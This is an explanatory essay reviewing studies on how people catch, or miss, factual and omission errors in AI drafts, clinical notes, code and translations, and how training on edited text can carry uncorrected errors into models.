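AI drafts rarely contain the misspellings that might alert a proofreader, and their factual errors tend to be plausible. They may also state those errors more confidently than a careful person would. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook errors.

### Confident and hesitant answers

The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Crowd workers then checked each response for ten kinds of error. Three concern content: false statements, *inconsistency* (misreporting something in the user's request, such as the article to be summarised) and self-contradiction. The other seven are bad grammar or spelling, repetition, wrong formatting, irrelevance, harmful content, refusing a reasonable request, and overstepping a chatbot's role, for instance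 by offering to make a phone call.

In a first experiment, other crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and inconsistencies had much less effect. Bad grammar had no measurable effect, probably because it was so rare. Like the other kinds of error that made no difference, it appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. The texts therefore contained too few surface errors for the experiment to compare how well people detect surface and deep errors.

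In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers, who didn't see these instructions, reported fewer inconsistencies and false statements than the researchers found in their own check of 300 responses for each kind of error. The shortfall was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones.

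The researchers found fewer false statements in the cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowd workers reported more false statements in the cautious responses, seemingly because they took hesitancy as a sign of error. The number of false statements they reported hardly varied with the complexity of the language, although the researchers found fewer in the more complex responses.

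These results mostly favour the surface view. The inconsistency result fits poorly with the task view, which predicts that fluent text mainly fools readers who have nothing to check it against. Crowd workers had the user's request in front of them, including the article when the task was a summary, and still reported too few inconsistencies. Having a source evidently isn't enough if readers don't compare the text with it closely. But an assertive tone also led crowd workers to underestimate repetition, which they could have noticed without a source.

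The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who knew what they expected to find and could presumably recognise an assertive response. They also compared how often each group reported an error, not whether both groups reported the same ones. Suppose the researchers find false statements in 30 of 100 responses and crowd workers report them in 20. If the researchers are right, the crowd workers missed at least 10. If five of their 20 reports were false alarms, they missed 15. Crowd workers did raise false alarms. When shown a response that belonged to a different request, they marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither factuality nor self-contradiction depends on the request.

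The models were also weak by today's standards. They included Llama 2 and Falcon, and the largest had 52 billion parameters. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which gives readers more reason to trust a confident answer. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and medicine, warns that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft. This is plausible, but the review cites no experiment that compares the two.

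Some evidence suggests that experts resist a confident tone. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI scribes' drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. When clinicians replaced wording, they added hedges such as "likely" more often than they removed them, so they noticed that the drafts were too definite. But a clinician may hedge for legal protection, like the one who learned to write "low suspicion for lupus". A clinician can also add "likely" to a wrong diagnosis without checking it.

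### Writers asked to improve the style

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits. The writers had to choose a category for each edit.

| Category | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
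| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Clichés | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense (together) | about 17% |

Nearly all of these are faults of style, but the table can't show whether editors miss factual errors. About three quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction, which has few facts to get wrong. The rest were travel and food writing, personal essays and advice, so a paragraph about new buildings in Prague could well have contained a false claim. But nobody asked the writers to look for false claims, and they could only have labelled one "Other", a category they used ten times. The seven categories came from a pilot study in which eight writers labelled their edits in their own words, and the material there was also mostly fiction.

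LAMP gives better evidence of how the amount of editing relates to quality. After editing each paragraph, the writers scored both the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. Paragraphs with lower original scores tended to have been edited more, but the correlation between original score and edit distance was only −0.31. Differences in perceived quality account for only about a tenth of the variation in how much the writers changed (0.31² ≈ 0.10). The relationship was this weak even though the writers could see the faults, had been asked to fix them, and scored the same paragraphs they had edited. Edit distance is probably an even poorer guide to errors that people don't see.

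Part of the variation comes from the editors. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. They agreed only partly on which passages needed work, and one writer often left alone a phrase that another wanted to change. A phrase that an editor leaves alone may therefore still have a fault, even a visible one.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a follow-up that uses writers' edits to train models to write better, reproduces a paragraph about a rainstorm that scored 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after. An editor can evidently double a text's score without checking any facts. This suits LAMP, which is about good prose, but a developer who wanted accurate text would need a different score.

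### Dictated notes, with and without the recording

Clinical notes contain important facts, and the person who signs a note usually took part in the visit. According to O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This seems like strong evidence for the signal view.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording to establish what the doctor had said. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. At least one such error appeared in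 63.6% of the software's drafts, 14.7% of the notes that transcriptionists had corrected and 7.8% of the signed notes.

The number of errors left at each stage shows that most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists. An AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the clinician, without a transcriptionist's review.

| Kind of error | In the software's draft | After the transcriptionist | In the signed note | Reduction by transcriptionists | Reduction by doctors |
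|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 94% | 29% |
| General English | 6,873 | 337 | 243 | 95% | 28% |
| Clinical information | 1,288 | 124 | 85 | 90% | 31% |
| Dropped words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Clinically significant | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |

(The rows overlap, since a dropped word may also be clinical information. The reductions are net, because people who correct a note sometimes add errors of their own.)

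The transcriptionists must have had the recording, because they put question marks where they couldn't make out what the doctor had said. They removed nearly as large a share of the errors in clinical information as of those in general English. They also did as well on dropped words as on errors overall. Someone listening to the recording will notice a dropped word even if the sentence still makes sense without it. This is what the task view predicts for people whose job is to compare a text with its source.

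Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the doctors listened to the recording again. The doctors had dictated the notes themselves, but half of them took more than 23 hours to sign after the corrected text came back. They removed a much smaller fraction of the errors than the transcriptionists had, but the comparison is unfair because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easier ones. The doctors removed about half of the remaining clinically significant errors and only 27% of the others. This suggests that they did not concentrate on trivial errors, but it is weak evidence because only 41 significant errors remained.

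One error that both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed was in a prescription. The doctor dictated a dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed* for pain, and the software dropped "as needed". The shortened instruction reads normally, but it means the patient should take the drug around the clock.

Some of the errors that doctors left in were easy to see. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained the transcriptionists' question marks, which the doctors were supposed to replace with the missing words. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant. The view that people catch visible errors and miss deep ones doesn't explain this. The simplest explanation is that some doctors signed the notes without reading them.

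These results may not carry over to today's AI scribes. Speech recognition in 2016 wrote down whatever the words sounded like, so one draft had a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. Many such errors are obvious nonsense. A language model that summarises the conversation is more likely to turn a misheard word into something plausible.

### Notes that an AI scribe has drafted

*One note in three* (2026) indicates roughly how many errors clinicians now have to find. It audited three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, some of them scripted. Software flagged thousands of possible errors, and two AI models tried to refute the important ones. This left 618 errors, with at least one in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. In some notes on telephone consultations, the scribe had recorded the patient's account as findings from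 a physical examination, which can't be done by phone.

A physician who worked on the audit upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they checked. These checks can identify false alarms but not errors the software missed. The audit's result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Under other standards, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained at least one.

*One note in three* found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one other study that counted in the same way. Yet omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors it counted, compared with 54 to 86% in other published audits. This low share must be largely due to the other kinds of error that the auditors included, so it is a misleading measure of how much these scribes leave out.

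O'Kane and colleagues say omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, but many omissions are harmless. In research they cite, AI scribes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Invented content was rarer, at 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, but 44% of it could have done so.

Clinicians do notice some omissions. Insertions made up 31% of the edits in the diff study by Guo and colleagues and 8% in LAMP, although the two projects counted insertions differently. In one neurology note, a clinician added a detailed history of an injury and a fuller description of each symptom. In interviews with Guo and colleagues, clinicians whose notes required more complex reasoning also said they restored details that the draft had left out.

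The unsupported edits that Jeong and colleagues consider risky for training are encouraging evidence about human correctors. Clinicians added things the software could not have known, such as what they had seen but not said aloud. This supports the signal view's claim that people who need a text will supply what is missing. But we can count only the details clinicians remembered to add. If Ms Ortega's doctor has forgotten that she fainted, the signed note will still look complete to anyone who wasn't there.

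How much of a draft gets edited also depends on the clinician. In the pilot at Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for part of this range, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors. A physician who changes 2% of the words may have excellent drafts, low standards or no time to read, so differences in these percentages may partly reflect differences between physicians rather than in the quality of drafts.

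### Questions that the AI didn't ask

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written. No clinician edited a draft for the study. The researchers collected 146,000 messages with clinicians' replies from a large academic hospital. They used about 144,000 of these for training, and the three test sets contained 700 messages in all.

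Suppose *m* pieces of content appear in both the draft and the clinician's reply, *a* appear only in the reply, so that she would have to add them, and *d* appear only in the draft, so that she would have to delete them. The researchers calculated

recall = *m*/(*m* + *a*) and precision = *m*/(*m* + *d*),

and combined the two into a single score, their harmonic mean. They treat this score as the share of the editing work that the draft saves, assuming that additions and deletions take equal effort.

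For one test set, paid clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 real messages. Drafts by three small open models, without special training, contained an average of 26% of what the clinicians wrote (recall), and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies (precision). The models did better on broad themes, such as giving a medical assessment or planning a test, with 74% recall and 49% precision. They often chose the right kind of thing to say but missed the clinician's specific content.

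These figures probably overstate how much clinicians would change. A clinician may be happy to send a sentence she wouldn't have written herself, and some of the additions and deletions the formula counts aren't errors.

The drafts were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking medicine for acid reflux and wrote that she still felt sick. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

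The advice about diet isn't wrong, so a physician who corrected the draft sentence by sentence would find nothing to fix. The study shows that physicians think of such questions when they write their own replies, but it can't show whether they still would after reading a sensible paragraph about food. Researchers worry that editors in that situation anchor on the draft.

Hospitals that have tried such drafts have produced little evidence on this point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in these pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they did use. Evidently they weren't approving every draft they saw. But the drafts were also generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so some of this editing may have been shortening, and its frequency doesn't show that clinicians were adding the missing questions.

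### What users tell a chatbot

Chatbot users rarely edit an answer directly, but they may tell the chatbot what is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that these remarks help models repair faults they would otherwise leave in. To test this, they had a model plant faults in good answers to 500 difficult questions. It swapped cause and effect, replaced a name or number with a similar one, reversed a logical condition or removed an essential detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive users is still valid without the condition that limits it to inactive users, but it deletes every user.

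All four are deep errors. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with and without feedback. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
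| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. The paper's title is too strong in stating that models cannot detect this signal, because the larger model fixed most of the planted faults without feedback. But human feedback would be most valuable for the faults it missed, and those were also harder for models to judge. The researchers took cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only with feedback, and asked a stronger model to choose between the revisions made with and without it. The stronger model preferred the successful revision 54.6% of the time for planted faults and only 34% of the time for real complaints.

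The results for real complaints are less reliable. The researchers counted a revision as a success if it did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. A model did the scoring, and its agreement with a human check was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model had already screened the complaints and judged that only 47.9% contained a lesson that would apply to other users. Many of the others were matters of taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

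None of this measures how often users notice a deep error. The model that planted the faults also wrote the feedback on them, so that feedback always identified the problem. The real complaints came from people who had noticed something they disliked, so the collection leaves out every fault that nobody spotted. To find the detection rate, researchers would have to give people answers with planted faults, such as the shortened database command, and count how many people object.

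## Why deep errors are missed: attention, knowledge or nothing to check against

Readers can miss a deep error because they aren't looking for it, don't know enough to recognise it, or have nothing to check the text against. The remedy depends on the cause. To tell the causes apart, experimenters have to change one and hold the others constant. Few have done this cleanly, but an experiment on code review comes close.

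### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Braz and colleagues wrote 160 lines of Java code for registering users of an online service and planted two security flaws in it. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

The researchers analysed reviews by 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years' professional experience, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability is. Two of these groups also had to work through a checklist, one with 22 security questions and the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the planted flaws.

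| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count of 28 developers out of 41 gives 68%.)

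According to the paper's abstract, asking for a focus on security increased the probability of detection eight times. In fact, eight is a ratio of odds. In the three groups that knew about the interest in security, 84 of 117 developers found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the other 33. The ratio of the odds is

(84/33) / (8/25) ≈ 8.

A few sentences of instruction from the researchers that mentioned security tripled the probability that developers would find a flaw, from 24% to 72%.

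The checklists made no clear difference, even the one tailored to the code. Yet 32 of the 76 developers who had a checklist said it helped, so reviewers' impressions of what improves detection are unreliable.

Because developers were assigned to groups at random, the results also suggest how many could have found each flaw but didn't. If 61% can find the MD5 flaw when asked and 21% find it unasked, about two thirds of those who can find it don't do so unprompted. For the password in the log, the figure is more than nine in ten. One developer who missed it reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but expected they would have missed it anyway.

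Asking developers about security roughly halved the misses for each flaw. Those who still missed the MD5 flaw mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, while those who still missed the password in the log more often said they had overlooked it. Inattention therefore explains much of the problem, as the task view predicts, but not all of it.

The experiment can't show whether concentrating on security made reviewers miss other bugs, because Braz and colleagues had removed every other fault they could find from the code. The instruction was also new to the reviewers, and developers who see the same request on every review at work may stop noticing it.

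### What experts add

The MD5 flaw is a good test of knowledge because the method's name appears in the code, so anyone who knows MD5 is insecure will see the problem at once. While designing the experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code. Each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they did better than most of the developers who had the same instructions.

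Comparisons between experts and lay readers often have a built-in bias, as Hosking and colleagues' did, because the experts' own verdicts count as the correct answers. Medical journals have run a fairer test by adding an expert to the review of randomly chosen papers and having other people judge the results.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled two trials of adding a statistical reviewer, covering 105 papers at a Spanish medical journal. The additional reviewer raised the revised papers' scores by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average paper that a statistician had reviewed scored higher than about 72% of the others. The score measured how fully and clearly a paper described its research, not how many errors remained in it. The pooled comparison also had no group with an additional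 non-expert reviewer, so the improvement may have come from having another reader rather than from the statistician's expertise.

Journals have also tried training their existing reviewers. Bruce and colleagues combined five comparisons, involving 616 reviewers, and found that training had no effect on the quality of the reviewers' reports. A later Cochrane review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement.

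These pooled results are limited evidence about detection, because only one of Cochrane's ten trials, the *BMJ* experiment, counted the errors reviewers found. In that trial, training helped slightly. Most of the others used different measures, such as editors' ratings of the reports, and an editor can rate a thorough report highly without knowing what it missed.

The training also didn't supply much specialist knowledge. In some trials, reviewers only received a copy of the editor's rating of their work. In others, they attended a workshop or discussed a review with a senior colleague. A day's workshop can remind a doctor to look at the statistics, but it can't give her a statistician's knowledge. The weak effect of training is therefore poor evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

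### Novices with a list of what should be there

Another option is to give the reader the experts' knowledge in writing while she works. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested an online tool based on CONSORT, a guideline on what reports of randomised trials should contain. Reviewers using the tool answer yes-or-no questions on each of eight topics from the guideline, such as how the researchers assigned treatments and what harms they observed. They also compare the trial's main outcome with the one in a public register, where researchers record their plans. A difference may mean that the researchers changed what they were measuring after seeing the results.

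The researchers recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed online training and then used the tool on one paper as first submitted to a journal. The researchers compared the participants' answers with the reports the journals' reviewers had written at the time, an average of 2.5 per paper. Pairs of experienced researchers provided the correct answers.

| | Novices with the tool | Journals' own reviewers |
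|---|---|---|
| Incomplete topics flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete topics wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

Incomplete topics are omissions, and novices caught over four times as many of them as the journals' reviewers did. A list of what a paper should contain makes a missing item much easier to notice, because the item shows up as an unanswered question.

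Chauvin and colleagues mainly measured how many of nine topics, including the main outcome, reviewers judged correctly. Novices averaged 6.39 and the journals' reviewers 5.03. But a reviewer who never flagged anything would have scored 5.46, because most topics had nothing to flag. Leaving a good passage alone counts as much as catching a bad one, so a reviewer who misses every error can look competent. The detection and false alarm rates in the table are more informative.

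Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the novices had advantages besides the tool. They had just been trained, and their only task was to check the nine topics. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and nobody had specifically asked them to check whether the reporting was complete. The reviewers may also have noticed some gaps without mentioning them.

Two other experiments help to separate these advantages. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check that the paper covered each one. The email made no clear difference. Published reports of trials adequately covered 69% of the items when reviewers had received it and 67% when they hadn't. In a parallel experiment with published plans for trials, the figure was 46% in both groups.

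In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had one researcher who knew the reporting guideline well check eight items in 12 papers and send the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. After revision, these papers covered an average of 7.0 items adequately, compared with 5.7 for 12 others that had only the usual review. The experiment was small, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six of the 24 papers because the journal rejected them before revision.

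A reminder did nothing for journal reviewers, although a similar one had a large effect on Braz and colleagues' developers. Two differences may explain this. The journal study measured published papers, which improve only if their authors act on the reviews. Also, the developers could make security their main concern, while the journal reviewers were emailed ten more things to check after agreeing to judge the whole paper, and some may not have read the email. Reminders probably work better when they narrow a reviewer's job than when they add to it.

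### Comparing a translation with the original

Translation offers the most direct test of how much it helps to have a source to check against. Robert asked 16 professional revisers to correct four press releases that students had translated from Dutch into French, using a different procedure for each text. The errors were the students' own, and a panel of specialists had agreed on them beforehand.

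| Procedure | Accuracy errors corrected | Errors of language or suitability corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the translation alone | 18% | 37% | 20 min 33 s |
| Compare it with the original | 46% | 41% | 26 min 43 s |
| Compare, then read the translation alone | 54% | 44% | 34 min 3 s |
| Read the translation alone, then compare | 42% | 48% | 31 min 30 s |

When revisers read the translation alone, they were twice as likely to correct a language error as an accuracy error, as the surface view predicts. The gap disappeared when they compared the translation with the original. Revisers corrected significantly more accuracy errors with every procedure that involved comparison than by reading the translation alone, but the differences for language errors could easily be due to chance.

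However, even the revisers in Robert's experiment who read the translation "alone" had the Dutch text on paper and could consult it whenever they were in doubt, though presumably they seldom were. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of using a source systematically, which depends on attention as well as access. Reading the translation alone, these professionals detected only 31% of the accuracy errors, even including those they noticed but didn't correct, which counts against Mossop's confidence in that method.

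Ipsen and Dam found a similarly small gap when revisers could see the source text. They gave nine final-year translation students and recent graduates a Spanish advertisement alongside a Danish translation with 45 known errors. The revisers detected 50% of the errors in conveying the original's meaning and 53% of the language errors. They noticed half of the omissions and 85% of the grammar errors, but only 41% of the misspellings, which the researchers had hidden from the spelling checker.

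The order of reading may matter too. The five revisers who began with the translation found 49 to 80% of the errors, and the four who began with the Spanish original found 38 to 47%. Someone who has just read the original knows what the translation should say, and may see that instead of what is there. But each reviser chose her own method, so the better revisers may have preferred to start with the translation.

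In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some AI answers came with sources and others didn't. Sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers and increase reliance on correct ones. But participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". Like a reviser who doesn't consult the original, a reader who trusts an answer because it has links, but doesn't open them, has something to check against and doesn't use it. The experiment measured reliance on whole answers, so it doesn't give a detection rate for individual errors.

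### Errors that nobody can find on the page

Some errors would escape even an attentive expert who has only the text. Suppose two clinic notes both say "propranolol, 80 mg twice a day". One doctor said 80 mg and the other, like Ms Ortega's, said 40 mg. If the notes are otherwise the same, a reader who has nothing else must treat them alike. If she queries such doses with probability *f*, then

detection rate = false alarm rate = *f*.

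She can catch more of the wrong doses by becoming more suspicious, but she will query the right ones at the same rate. If one such dose in 20 is wrong, 19 in 20 of her queries will be false alarms, whatever the value of *f*. Reading more slowly won't help. Medical knowledge will help only if something in the note makes one dose less likely than the other, in which case the notes do give different evidence. Otherwise, she needs something outside the note to check the dose against.

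The same argument applies to omissions. A note that doesn't mention fainting could be accurate for a patient who never fainted. A form with a required entry for fainting would expose the gap, as the questions in Chauvin and colleagues' tool do for trials. But if the AI fills in "no", the omission becomes a plausible false statement, and the reader again has nothing to check it against. A form also covers only what its designer expected to matter.

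A reader can miss an error in an AI draft even when a good source exists, because they may not have opened it. In Chauvin and colleagues' study, the journals' reviewers flagged four of the 36 papers with a changed main outcome. The paper itself may not reveal such a change, but the reviewers could have looked up the trial if it was in a public register. Many errors that seem undetectable can likewise be checked against a source, and a link next to the claim might be enough to get someone to check.

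### What each remedy costs

The easiest way to counter inattention is to ask readers to concentrate on one kind of error, but they may then overlook other kinds or flag text that is correct. Braz and colleagues' results cover only the two planted flaws, so they don't show whether either problem occurred. Marking the errors, as Shafto did, would direct attention more precisely, but somebody has to find them first.

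If a source exists but readers aren't using it, comparing the text with it is worth the extra time. In Robert's experiment, comparison took about six minutes longer for a press release of roughly 500 words, and revisers corrected two and a half times as many accuracy errors. But comparison can also lead people to introduce errors into correct passages. Ipsen and Dam describe an earlier experiment by Brunette and co-authors in which revisers who compared the texts corrected more errors but also introduced more than when they read the translation alone.

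Expert checking takes longer. Blanco and colleagues' specialist spent an average of 87 minutes on each paper to check eight items. Chauvin and colleagues asked their trained novices to take no more than 30 minutes, but the novices raised many more false alarms than the journals' reviewers. They did worst on harms, where they flagged 69 of the 71 incomplete reports but also 44 of the 48 complete ones. Those flags would be little more useful to an editor than asking every author for more about harms.

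False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Across all nine topics, the novices flagged 84% of those with a problem and 37% of those without. Since 39% of topics had a problem, about three flags in five were correct. If only 5% had a problem and the novices performed just as well, the share of correct flags would be

(0.05 × 0.84) / (0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.37) ≈ 0.11.

Almost nine flags in ten would then be false alarms. A good AI draft, with an error in one statement out of 20, is closer to this second case, so a tool that works well on poor drafts could waste a lot of time on better ones. Critic models have the same problem, since catching more errors also means raising more false alarms. Access to the source can reduce this wasted time. For example, a reader who has the prescription can dismiss a mistaken query about a dose in seconds.

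Robert's results give little reason to add a separate reading for substance if the first reading already includes a full comparison. The two-stage procedures took five to seven minutes longer, and the share of accuracy errors corrected was higher in one order and lower in the other. According to Ipsen and Dam, Robert and Van Waes found no statistically significant difference in quality among the three procedures that included comparison.

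A separate check is more promising when it adds something the ordinary reading lacks. Blanco and colleagues' specialist, who had a guideline and one clearly defined job, improved the papers, whereas Speich and colleagues' reminder to the usual reviewers did not. But the specialist also brought extra time and expertise, so the improvement may not have come from making the check separate. To find out, researchers would have to compare one reading for everything with two readings that divide the work, using the same people, sources and total time. For now, the best-supported choice is to have someone compare the content with its source, statement by statement, whether or not they also correct the style.

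## What training does with an error nobody corrected

In Robert's experiment, even professional revisers who compared a translation with its original left about half of the accuracy errors uncorrected. When developers train a model on corrected text, such errors enter the training data along with the corrections. Their effect on the model depends on the training method.

Misra and colleagues consider three training methods that use the same record of a context *x*, a draft *y* and the user's edited version *y′*. A developer can train the model to imitate *y′*, to prefer *y′* to *y*, or to write drafts with a low *edit cost* *c*, which is the edit distance from *y* to *y′*. To see how the methods differ, suppose *x* is a transcript of Ms Ortega's visit in which her doctor says "40 mg", but the draft note has "80 mg". The doctor rewrites the clumsy sentence about the headaches, doesn't notice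 the wrong dose, and signs the note.

### Imitating the edited note

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. *Fine-tuning* on *y′* means adjusting the model to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y′*ₜ | *x*, *y′*₁ … *y′*ₜ₋₁).

Each term in the sum depends on the probability of one token of the edited note, given the transcript and the tokens before it. The term for "80" falls only if "80" becomes more likely, so the model learns to write 80 mg when the transcript has 40 mg.

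A single note with a missed error has little influence on a model, but thousands with the same kind of error have more. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a wrong dose and doctors correct 40% of those. Then 6% of the edited notes still contain a wrong dose, and a model that imitates them perfectly will make the error 6% of the time. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the error rate even when doctors miss most of the errors. But it can harm a model that is already more accurate than the edited notes, perhaps because an older model wrote the drafts. If the new model gets the dose wrong in only 3% of notes, imitating the edited notes could double its error rate.

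*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) describes this situation at Amazon, where the available corrections came from editors who had revised the output of older translation systems instead of translating from scratch. Much of the old wording therefore survived. In Hindi, it took an average of 0.43 edits per word to turn the old system's output into the corrected version, compared with 0.52 for a newer model's output. The researchers think such corrected translations are typically worse than the newer model's own on most counts, but better on a few, such as following the company's style guide.

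After fine-tuning on about 24,000 of the corrected translations, the newer model's output passed a fluency check 12.1 percentage points more often. It passed an accuracy check 1.5 points more often, so imitating the corrected translations didn't make the output less accurate in this case. But the share that passed all seven of the researchers' checks rose by only 1.8 points.

### Rewarding the words that the editor kept

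Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the draft. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, proposed a method called SALT that uses both versions. It lines up the draft with the edited text and sorts the words into those the editor removed, kept and added. Training then makes the removed words less likely and the kept and added words more likely. With all weights equal, the quantities to reduce are

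for the draft: −Σ(removed) log(1 − *p*) − Σ(kept) log *p*

for the edited text: −Σ(kept) log *p* − Σ(added) log *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word in question. (The paper's printed formula for the edited text penalises added words, but that contradicts its stated aims and is presumably a mistake.)

The doctor kept the "80", so it appears in both sums. SALT rewards the wrong dose twice, while fine-tuning on the edited note rewards it once.

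Yao and colleagues describe the content that a draft and its edited version share as "human-verified information". Their data came from 215 visit notes that doctors and scribes had edited during their normal work, without special instructions. On average, the editors changed 6.17% of the tokens. SALT treats the other 94% as verified, although many of those words may have survived because nobody checked them.

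The reported gains are small. On test notes, SALT scored 58.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the edited version, compared with 57.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. For overlap of medical terms, the scores were 62.1 and 61.0. The margins of error overlap in both cases. SALT's output contained about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed and about 3% more of those they had kept.

All of these scores use the edited note as the right answer. A model therefore gets credit for matching the wrong "80 mg" in Ms Ortega's note and loses it for writing the correct "40 mg". GPT-4 also ranked summaries of 500 test examples, with access to the conversations, and SALT's came first. GPT-4 could have noticed a wrong dose, but it ranked the summaries on overall quality, so the result can't show whether SALT's contained fewer errors.

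### Preferring the edited note to the draft

The second method treats the two versions as a preference pair. A common way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which increases

[log π(*y′*|*x*) − log π(*y*|*x*)] − [log π_ref(*y′*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*)].

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to the whole text *y*, and π_ref is a copy of the model frozen before training, so training can change only the first bracket.

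The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If two texts begin with the same 30 words, those words add the same amount to both sums and cancel exactly when DPO takes the difference. An error in those words therefore has no direct effect on training. This would have been true of the dose if it had come before the clumsy sentence.

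In the Ortega note, the dose comes after the rewritten sentence, so the "80" follows different words in the two versions and almost cancels out in DPO, but not exactly. Suppose the model gives "80" a probability of 0.62 after the new sentence and 0.60 after the clumsy one. The logarithms differ by about 0.03, whereas the same word adds −log 0.62, or about 0.48, to the fine-tuning sum. In principle, DPO could still teach the model to write "80" after good prose and some other number after bad prose, but the effect should usually be slight, and the model will mostly go on making the error about as often as before.

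Yao and colleagues also tried DPO on the same edited notes, using the small language model GPT-2. DPO scored 0.37 to 0.38 for word overlap, depending on a setting, compared with 0.39 for SALT. They suspect that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, even though the edited note keeps most of the draft's words. This is only partly right, because DPO also rewards those words in the edited note, which offsets the penalty. A better explanation may be that DPO gains nothing from the words the editor kept, which is a disadvantage when they are correct but helps when the editor has missed an error.

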